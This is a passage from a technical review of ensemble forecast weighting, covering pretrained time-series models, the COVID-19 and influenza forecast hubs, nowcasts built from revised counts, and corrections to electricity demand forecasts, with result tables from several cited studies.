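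Differences between the base models probably explain most of the disagreement. All of Cerqueira and Torgo's models predicted from the same five past values, so their errors were probably similar and better weights could gain little. They had also already discarded the worst quarter of the models, so their equal-weight average made some use of past accuracy. Bosch and colleagues' median did not, and their test with the weaker pool shows how much the gain from weighting can shrink without the strong models.

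The number of series per weight matters most for rules that react strongly to past errors. With 50 errors per model, inverse-squared-error weights lose only about 2% for two equally accurate models with independent errors. Picking the single best model loses all the benefit of averaging if a chance difference decides the choice. This fits Cerqueira and Torgo's study, where the mild windowing rule ranked well and picking the recent best model ranked badly.

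Long horizons make it harder to estimate weights from one series. A window of 50 observations contains fewer than three separate stretches of 18 steps. With thousands of series, a single window can supply many long-horizon errors. A long horizon doesn't by itself make weighting fail, since Bosch and colleagues' horizons were mostly longer than 18 steps.

Neither study tested both kinds of weights on both pools, so this explanation is still partly a guess, though it fits the earlier calculations for two models.

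### How widely to share the weights

Ensemble weights can fall between one set for everything and a separate set for each series. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series*, Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023) use the data to set how much the weights may vary across series, forecast steps and quantiles. They add a penalty for each kind of variation, and a very large penalty forces the weights to be the same.

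The method uses three successive windows:

1. For each setting of the penalties, estimate the weights on the first window.
2. Refit the base models, combine their forecasts of the second window with those weights, and keep the setting with the lowest loss.
3. Estimate the weights again on the second window with that setting.
4. Refit the base models once more and forecast the third window, which serves as the test.

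Hasson and colleagues prove that choosing among weighting schemes by their held-out performance can't do much worse, on average, than the best scheme in the set. For a finite set, the penalty for having more schemes grows only with the logarithm of their number. The proof assumes independent observations, so it doesn't apply directly to time series.

They tested the method with six base models on five datasets. The table gives the quantile loss.

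| Method | Electricity | Kaggle | M4 daily | Traffic | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.156 | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.387 |
| Median | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.349 |
| Best single model on the previous window | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.099 | 0.334 |
| Separate weights for every series, step and quantile | 0.048 | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.099 | 0.337 |
| Tuned sharing | 0.049 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.319 |

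Tuned sharing beat the simple mean on every dataset except Kaggle, and beat fully separate weights on every dataset except Electricity.

Fully separate weights beat both the mean and the median on four of the five datasets. This is surprising because each set of six weights was estimated from one observed value, the case in which estimated weights should do worst. Differences between the base models again help explain the result. On the daily M4 data, four of the six models had losses of about 0.034, while one had a loss of 0.122, so an equal-weight mean was easy to beat. Some errors may also recur at the same step of each window. For example, if a model is always too low in the morning, one morning's error can help correct the next morning's forecast.

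On the Kaggle dataset, exponential smoothing and ARIMA each had a loss of about 0.12 on their own, and every combination did worse. The fully separate weights had a loss 65% higher than ARIMA alone. Simply choosing one model based on the previous window selected ARIMA.

Hasson and colleagues also added artificial noise to the base forecasts, at a level that differed from series to series. On the electricity data, the loss of the simple mean rose from 0.062 to 0.134, while that of tuned sharing rose only from 0.049 to 0.051. This shows that weights that vary by series can help when different models suit different series. But the noise levels stayed the same in every window, which guaranteed that past accuracy would predict future accuracy.

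### Weighting pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster is a neural network trained once on series from many fields, which a user can then apply to a new series without further training. This removes a weakness of leave-last-out weights, because the model scored on the held-out block is the same one that makes the final forecast. It also reduces the compute needed to collect errors from many origins.

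In *Synapse*, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined six such models on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 23 datasets and more than 144,000 series. Their method weights each model in inverse proportion to its average error in a recent window. It draws 1,500 random values from the models' forecast distributions, taking more from models with larger weights, and uses these values as the combined distribution.

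The method also updates the weights between forecast steps. After the first step there is no actual value to score the models against, so it scores them against the median of the combined forecast, drops the oldest observation from the window, and recomputes the weights for the next step. This shifts weight towards models that agree with the consensus, without adding information about what will happen. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise an outlier that is right.

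The table gives the MASE for short, medium and long horizons.

| Forecast | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai2, the best single model overall | 0.695 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| Median of the six models | 0.707 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| Synapse | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.719 |

Synapse didn't beat the best single model at short horizons, but it did at medium and long ones. Cerqueira and Torgo found the opposite pattern for adaptive weights. A likely reason is that giving less weight to the three older Moirai models in Synapse's pool helped more at long horizons. Their errors were 16–28% above those of the best single model at short horizons and 25–32% above at long ones.

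Das and colleagues also ran the method with equal weights to measure the effect of the weights alone. Equal weights gave an overall MASE of 0.738, and changing the weights improved it by 2.6%. The gain was 6% on data from websites and cloud computing, about 1–2% in four other fields, and almost nothing for sales and nature data. This test doesn't separate the effect of real recent errors from that of agreement with the consensus. The model with the largest weight was the most accurate at about 24% of the steps, compared with 17% for a random choice among six models.

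Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, report larger gains over equal weights. They forecast 96 steps ahead on eight benchmark datasets, using pools of four pretrained models or four small models trained on each dataset. They split each dataset in time order into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data. Their conventional methods included inverse-MSE weights and non-negative least-squares weights, each estimated once and kept fixed.

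| Weights | Average MSE, pretrained models | Average MSE, small models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.190 | 0.317 |
| Inverse MSE, from validation data | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Inverse MSE, from training data | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| Least squares, from validation data | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Least squares, from training data | 0.161 | 0.135 |
| REATS | 0.138 | 0.108 |

Least-squares weights estimated on the validation data gave a lower average MSE than equal weights, by 16% for the pretrained models and 52% for the small ones. But equal weights were a weak baseline, because both pools contained models that were very bad on some datasets. One small model had an average MSE of 1.67, more than five times that of the equal-weight combination. On the weather data, one pretrained model had an MSE of 0.57, compared with 0.077 for equal weights and 0.007 for least-squares weights. On the exchange-rate data, where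 no pretrained model was that bad, least-squares weights did slightly worse than equal weights, at 0.197 against 0.193. Dropping the failed models and weighting the rest equally would probably have achieved much of the average gain.

The results for the small models are also evidence against relying on the most recent block. Weights estimated on the training data did better on average than weights estimated on the validation data, even though the models had been fitted to the training data. The training period was older but seven times as long. On exchange rates, least-squares weights had an MSE of 0.263 when estimated on the validation data and 0.156 when estimated on the training data. For the pretrained models, weights from the two periods were about equally good.

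REATS sets new weights for each stretch of a series. It fine-tunes a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce them. The model receives a written description of the series, including features such as trend and noise, and the weights that suited three similar past stretches. The average MSE of REATS was 13% below that of the best conventional method for the pretrained models and 20% below for the small ones, so fixed weights left considerable room for improvement on these datasets.

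Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, come closest to plain leave-last-out validation. They train one small general model, then briefly train copies of it on particular kinds of data, such as hourly or monthly series. For a new dataset, they hold out a final stretch as long as the forecast horizon and use it either to pick the best copy or to weight the copies by greedy selection. Picking one copy with about 4 million parameters gave accuracy close to that of general models with 200 to 500 million.

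Weighting the copies was only slightly more accurate than picking one, and Kayaalp and colleagues doubt that the difference justifies running several models. The copies all come from the same parent, so they probably make similar errors, which limits how much averaging can improve accuracy. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) says that how to make combinations of pretrained models consistently better than selecting one is an open question. It also warns that signals such as past validation performance may miss changes in how a series behaves.

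### When a model has already seen the test data

Holding out the last block doesn't prevent leakage from pretraining. If the pretraining data included the series, the model may have learned from the values that the forecaster is withholding. For example, some of Bosch and colleagues' datasets come from the paper that introduced Chronos, so Chronos-Bolt may have trained on parts of them.

Leakage can make weighting look useful when it is harmful. Suppose a pretrained model and an ordinary one have independent errors and each has an MSE of 100 on new data. On a benchmark the pretrained model has already seen, its MSE is 50 in both the validation and test blocks. Weighting by inverse squared error then gives it two thirds of the weight.

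| Weights | MSE on the benchmark | MSE on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37.5 | 50 |
| Two thirds on the pretrained model | 33.3 | 55.6 |

The estimated weights beat equal weights by 11% on the benchmark but do 11% worse on new data. A separate test block doesn't reveal the problem, because the pretrained model was also trained on that block.

Kayaalp and colleagues avoided this on their main benchmark by excluding all its datasets from training, including the earlier parts of each series. A forecaster using someone else's pretrained model can't do that, but can estimate the weights on observations recorded after the model's release and test the combination on still later ones. If the model was released recently, the validation block may be very short.

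## What happened when past performance set the weights for operational forecasts?

Forecasts published in real time avoid the leakage that can spoil a benchmark, because nobody can train a model on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But teams drop out or submit forecasts that are wildly wrong, outcomes arrive late, and the agencies that publish them often revise them. Epidemic and electricity forecasters have tested weighted combinations under these conditions.

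### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from teams in universities, companies and government. The teams forecast reported deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead, and from July 2020 they also forecast reported cases. The Hub combined the forecasts, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined forecasts in its official communications. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe how they chose the method for combining the forecasts.

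Each team submitted a set of quantiles, 23 for deaths and seven for cases. The Hub scored them with the *weighted interval score*, which averages a penalty over all the quantiles. For the median, the penalty is the absolute error. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is nine times as large when the outcome is above the quantile as when it is the same distance below. If that quantile is 150 deaths, the penalty is 6 for an outcome of 120 and 54 for an outcome of 180.

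Teams often skipped weeks or states, so Ray and colleagues compared each pair of models only on forecasts that both had made. They averaged these comparisons into a relative score, where lower is better and a simple baseline that repeats the latest weekly count scores 1.

The weighted combination then took four steps each week:

1. Compute every model's relative score over the previous 12 weeks of forecasts, using only outcomes already known.
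2. Keep the ten models with the best scores.
3. Give them exponential weights based on their relative scores.
4. At each quantile level, take the weighted median of the ten forecasts.

The only number to estimate in step 3 is $\theta$, which sets how strongly the weights favour the better models. Suppose one model has a relative score of 0.5 and the other nine score 1. The best model gets a weight of 0.10 if $\theta$ is zero, 0.30 if it is 2.7 and 0.94 if it is 10. Each week the researchers tried a range of values and kept the one that would have given the combination the best score over the 12 weeks. With 50 states, each model has about 2,100 forecasts with known outcomes in that window, although unexpected national changes affect many of them at once.

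Ray and colleagues developed the method on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021. They stopped changing it on 3 May 2021 and tracked its performance until March 2022, in the United States and in 32 European countries covered by a similar hub. The table compares the weighted median with an equal-weight median of all the models.

| | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, development period | Better | Better |
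| United States, after May 2021 | Better | Worse |
| Europe, after May 2021 | Worse | Worse |

For US cases after May 2021, the weighted median's average score was worse than the equal-weight median's by about 2,400 weekly cases per state. A researcher who had seen only the development-period results, through April 2021, would have concluded that weighting worked for both.

### Why weighting worked for deaths and failed for cases

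Reported cases rise and fall some weeks before reported deaths, so a model of deaths can use case counts to anticipate a turning point. Models of cases had no comparable early signal, and even the best often just extended the recent trend.

A few models that forecast deaths stayed accurate throughout, so they received higher weights. The weighted combination was more accurate than the equal-weight median in nearly every week. In November 2021 the Hub adopted the weighted combination for its official forecasts of deaths.

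The weighted case forecasts at first relied on LNQ-ens1, which did well until its team stopped submitting in June 2021. The weights then shifted to Karlen-pypm, which in July was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave and had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during the Omicron wave in January 2022. Both times, the weights moved towards the successful model just as it began to overshoot.

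Some of this lag is unavoidable. A four-week-ahead forecast made at the start of a wave can't be scored until four weeks later, when a fast wave may be close to its peak. Ray and colleagues also computed the weights that would have been best each week. These were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so even knowing last week's best weights exactly would have been little help in choosing this week's. Noise in estimating $\theta$ is unlikely to be the main problem, since 2,100 forecasts are enough to estimate a single number fairly well.

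Weighting reduced accuracy mainly around the peaks. Ray and colleagues examined forecasts made one week before each of 159 local peaks in state case counts. The weighted combination was more accurate than the equal-weight median for the peak week itself, but it overshot by much more in the weeks after. Near the 146 peaks in deaths, the two did about equally well.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and also found that the Hub's weighted ensemble did not beat its simple median. The most accurate forecasts by most measures came from LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine learning models. Its team set the weights by hand every week, based on the previous week's performance. Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the hand-set weights, the component models or the data made LNQ-ens1 accurate,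 so its results aren't clear evidence for basing weights on only the latest performance. LNQ-ens1 also stopped before the Delta wave, so it wasn't tested in the conditions in which the Hub's weights failed.

Better weights could not have fully corrected the case forecasts. In the growth phases of three waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

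### Window length, horizons and caps

During development, Ray and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks and the full history. Windows of 8 to 12 weeks were perhaps slightly better, but the differences were small. These tests ended before the Delta and Omicron waves, so they don't show whether a shorter window would have worked better then.

Separate weights for each horizon slightly improved the forecasts one and two weeks ahead and slightly worsened those three and four weeks ahead. The short-horizon forecasts improved because long-horizon errors mostly determine shared weights. The long-horizon forecasts worsened because of a lack of data. With a four-week window, only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts has known outcomes. The loss at long horizons shrank as the window grew, which is consistent with this explanation.

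Separate weights for each quantile made the scores worse and the forecast distributions too narrow. Bosch and colleagues had found the opposite on their benchmark, but they had far more data for each weight in many of their datasets.

Ray and colleagues also estimated all the weights directly by minimising the combination's score. The best versions did about as well as the one-parameter formula, but their accuracy depended more on the window length and the number of models. The researchers therefore chose the formula for the test that began in May 2021.

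In January 2022, after the weights had failed for case forecasts, the researchers tested a cap on the largest weight. They enforced the cap by limiting $\theta$, which makes all the weights more equal instead of reducing only the largest. In the earlier example, a cap of 0.3 keeps $\theta$ at or below 2.7.

For cases, capping each model's weight at 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the average score, and almost all of the improvement came from forecasts made near the peaks. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or higher made little difference because the weights rarely concentrated on one model. A cap of 0.1, which gives the ten selected models equal weights, did not help with either. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3 that month. But Ray and colleagues chose it using the same waves that had exposed the problem, and they warn against treating the result as a true test.

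### Outliers and missing models

On 15 February 2021, the data for Ohio showed a huge spike in deaths because the state had reported a backlog. A week later, the data provider had spread those deaths over earlier weeks, but in the meantime the models had produced forecasts for Ohio that differed by several orders of magnitude.

A single faulty forecast can badly distort a mean. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and later results supported that choice. The equal-weight mean and median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. Weighting also gave some protection when the faulty forecast came from a model with a poor record, but it increased the error when that model had a large weight.

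Removing extreme forecasts before combining them is risky in an epidemic because the extreme forecast is sometimes right. At the start of new waves of cases, at most two models accurately predicted the exponential growth. A filter that compared each forecast with the others, or with recent counts, could easily have removed their forecasts.

Missing forecasts probably explain part of the failure in Europe. About half of the European teams forecast only a few countries, whereas nearly all the US teams covered all 50 states. As a result, many of the ten models with the best scores across Europe had no forecast for a given country. Suppose only two of the ten cover Portugal, with weights of 0.15 and 0.05. Rescaling changes these weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the combination uses only two models, while the equal-weight median still uses every model available for Portugal. Ray and colleagues suggest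 keeping all the models, or estimating weights separately for groups of countries that the same teams cover. They did not test either idea on the European data.

### Influenza

Influenza forecasters had used performance-based weights before the pandemic. A network of research teams built an ensemble of 21 forecasting systems, tested it on seven past seasons and then used it to forecast one more in real time. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, the CDC adopted the approach as its main forecast for the 2018/19 season.

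The CDC's current influenza programme, FluSight, forecasts hospital admissions using an equal-weight median of the models' forecasts. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, this ensemble was the second most accurate model in 2021–22 and the fifth in 2022–23. A forecaster who could identify the models that ranked higher early in the season would gain some accuracy.

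In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested the COVID-19 Hub's weighting formula on three seasons of FluSight forecasts, using windows of two, four and six weeks and a cap of 0.3. The table gives the weighted interval score relative to the equal-weight median, so a value below 1 means the weighted ensemble did better than the median.

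| Combination and window | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
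| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In each of the six columns, at least one weighted version beat the equal-weight median, but no single version did so in all of them. With six versions to choose from, the best will often beat the median partly by luck. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equal-weight median may remain the better choice until one weighted version wins consistently.

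The state results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. Both versions with a two-week window beat the equal-weight median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. The national weights were estimated from only one series, while the state weights pooled errors from every state and territory. That may be why a two-week window was long enough for the states but not for the nation. However, three seasons are very few, and some of the gain may come from which models were included. The weighted versions used only models that had submitted forecasts in every week of the window, which left between four and nine models for the states in 2022–23.

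In the national results for 2022–23, the weighted means performed worse than the equal-weight median, with scores two to nearly four times as high. The weighted medians' scores stayed within 10% of the equal-weight median's.

Performance-based weights also aren't available at the start of each season. Teams change their models from year to year, so Frutos and colleagues couldn't carry weights over, and they began their comparison only after six weeks of submissions. One alternative is to start with equal weights and move away from them slowly. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) applies this approach to one-week-ahead FluSight forecasts. The weights barely differed early in the season, and later a few models gained weight while several others lost it. But the analysis included only teams that submitted every week, and those teams can't be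 identified at the start of a season.

### When the outcomes are incomplete

Agencies often publish a count before all the reports are in and then revise it for weeks. Ray and colleagues therefore computed each week's weights from the data available at the time. They found that the models' relative accuracy can change dramatically when the counts are revised, so a backtest on revised data can make weighting look much better than it would have been in practice.

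The problem is worse when the revisions take longer than the forecaster can wait. Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) studied German COVID-19 hospitalisation figures, which grew for at least 40 days after first publication, in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*. Eight models produced daily *nowcasts*, which are estimates of the final value of a still-incomplete count. A forecaster who waits for final values must ignore the models' performance over the last 40 days, probably the most relevant period.

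Amaral and colleagues tried filling the gap with the current median estimate from the equal-weight ensemble. This favours models that agree with the ensemble, but the counts for the older days in the gap are almost complete, so the estimates for those days are based mostly on real data. When they used past errors to correct individual models, filling the gap improved nearly all of them. A version that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates took much longer to compute and made little difference.

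Over 81 days in early 2022, weighting each model in inverse proportion to its past score did about as well as equal weights or slightly better, but Amaral and colleagues don't consider the difference meaningful. A more flexible version, which also estimated how strongly to favour the better models and how far to rescale the result, did worse on the national figures. On the state figures, with 16 times as much data, it slightly beat equal weights but not the inverse-score weights. The weighted versions did improve the prediction intervals, which had been too narrow.

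Correcting each model before averaging improved every model on its own, but the average of the corrected models was less accurate than the average of the originals. Amaral and colleagues suggest that applying the same kind of correction to all eight models made them more alike, so averaging cancelled less of their error. Liu and Vasnev found a similar result with unemployment forecasts.

### Electricity demand in seven European zones

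Transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids, publish a forecast of the next day's electricity demand for each zone. Outsiders can't retrain the underlying models, but they can use past errors to correct the forecasts. Kim and colleagues did this for seven zones with the method described earlier. It combines the existing forecast with two corrected versions, one fixed and one that keeps learning, and sets the initial weights using held-out days.

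The table gives the change in MSE compared with the published forecast, averaged over five runs.

| Zone | Fixed correction | Learning correction | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | −0.5% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | −10.1% |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | −0.3% |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | −0.1% |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | −2.4% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −25.0% |
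| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −57.3% |

The combination lowered the average MSE in all seven zones, but in Denmark and Belgium the reduction was smaller than the variation between runs. The safest conclusion is that it helped a lot in three zones, helped a little in Portugal, and did no harm in the others.

The single corrections were much riskier. Denmark had the most accurate published forecast, which left little to correct, and the learning correction nearly doubled its MSE. Another correction, which Kim and colleagues fitted once to the held-out data and left out of the combination, raised Denmark's MSE by 102% and lowered Hungary's by 56%. The accuracy of a published forecast did not reliably predict whether correcting it would help. Portugal's and Germany's forecasts were almost equally accurate, yet this second correction raised the MSE by 3% in Portugal and lowered it by 16% in Germany.

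Equal weights improved the forecasts in only four of the seven zones, because a very bad correction still got a third of the weight. Weights based on the inverse of recent errors did better, but they were still close to equal in most zones. The combination's exponential updates moved the weights much further from equal. In Hungary almost all the weight went to the learning correction, while in Denmark 64% stayed on the published forecast.

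### When the held-out days mislead

Kim and colleagues also tried plain intercept correction, using the average of recent errors. Used alone, it lowered the MSE by an average of 18.1% across the zones, compared with 13.7% for the combination, but it raised Denmark's MSE by 23%.

Adding this correction to the combination increased the average gain to 20.9% but raised Denmark's MSE by 5%. The correction had done well on the held-out days there, so it started with 60% of the weight. The updates later cut its weight to almost nothing, but the first forecasts had already used the wrong weights. When the researchers repeated the test with outcomes that arrived 30 days late, the four-part combination raised Belgium's MSE by 16%, whereas the original three-part version had lowered it by 6.5%.

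The main danger of leave-last-out weights in live use is that the validation block may be misleading. Updating can correct the weights once new outcomes arrive, but every forecast made before then depends on the old ones.

### Provisional and settled demand

The operators' provisional demand figures are available within an hour, but the settled figures can take up to three months. In the results so far, Kim and colleagues trained and scored the combination on provisional figures. The next table shows all scores against the settled figures. Its last column shows the scores for a simple alternative, which multiplies the published forecast by the past ratio of settled to provisional demand for each hour of the day.

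| Zone | Average revision | Trained on provisional figures | Trained on settled figures, 30 days late | Fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −53.2% | −46.9% | +33.4% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −0.1% | −9.2% | −12.7% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.6% | −15.7% | −4.4% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | +0.2% | −6.5% | −9.0% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | +0.4% | −11.2% | +66.4% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −43.7% | −38.7% |
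| Italy | 9.4% | +6.2% | −50.3% | −81.8% |

After training on provisional figures, the combination improved forecasts in four zones, but by less than 1% in two of them. Italy had the largest revisions, and the shared bias described earlier turned its 10% gain into a 6% loss.

In six of the seven zones, correct outcomes that arrived 30 days late were more useful than biased ones that arrived promptly. The exception was Hungary, where the figures hardly changed, so the delay only made the weights and corrections less current.

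The fixed ratio was the best option in Italy, where the revisions followed a stable pattern. In Denmark the ratio had drifted by about three percentage points since the training period, which raised the MSE by two thirds.

Kim and colleagues couldn't test the full three-month delay because computing the initial weights would have used 291 of the 297 held-out days, leaving only six for fitting the learning correction. A weekly series of influenza-like illness, with 966 observations over more than 18 years, was also too short for their standard procedure. When they shortened the procedure, a single correction beat the combination in all 50 comparisons.
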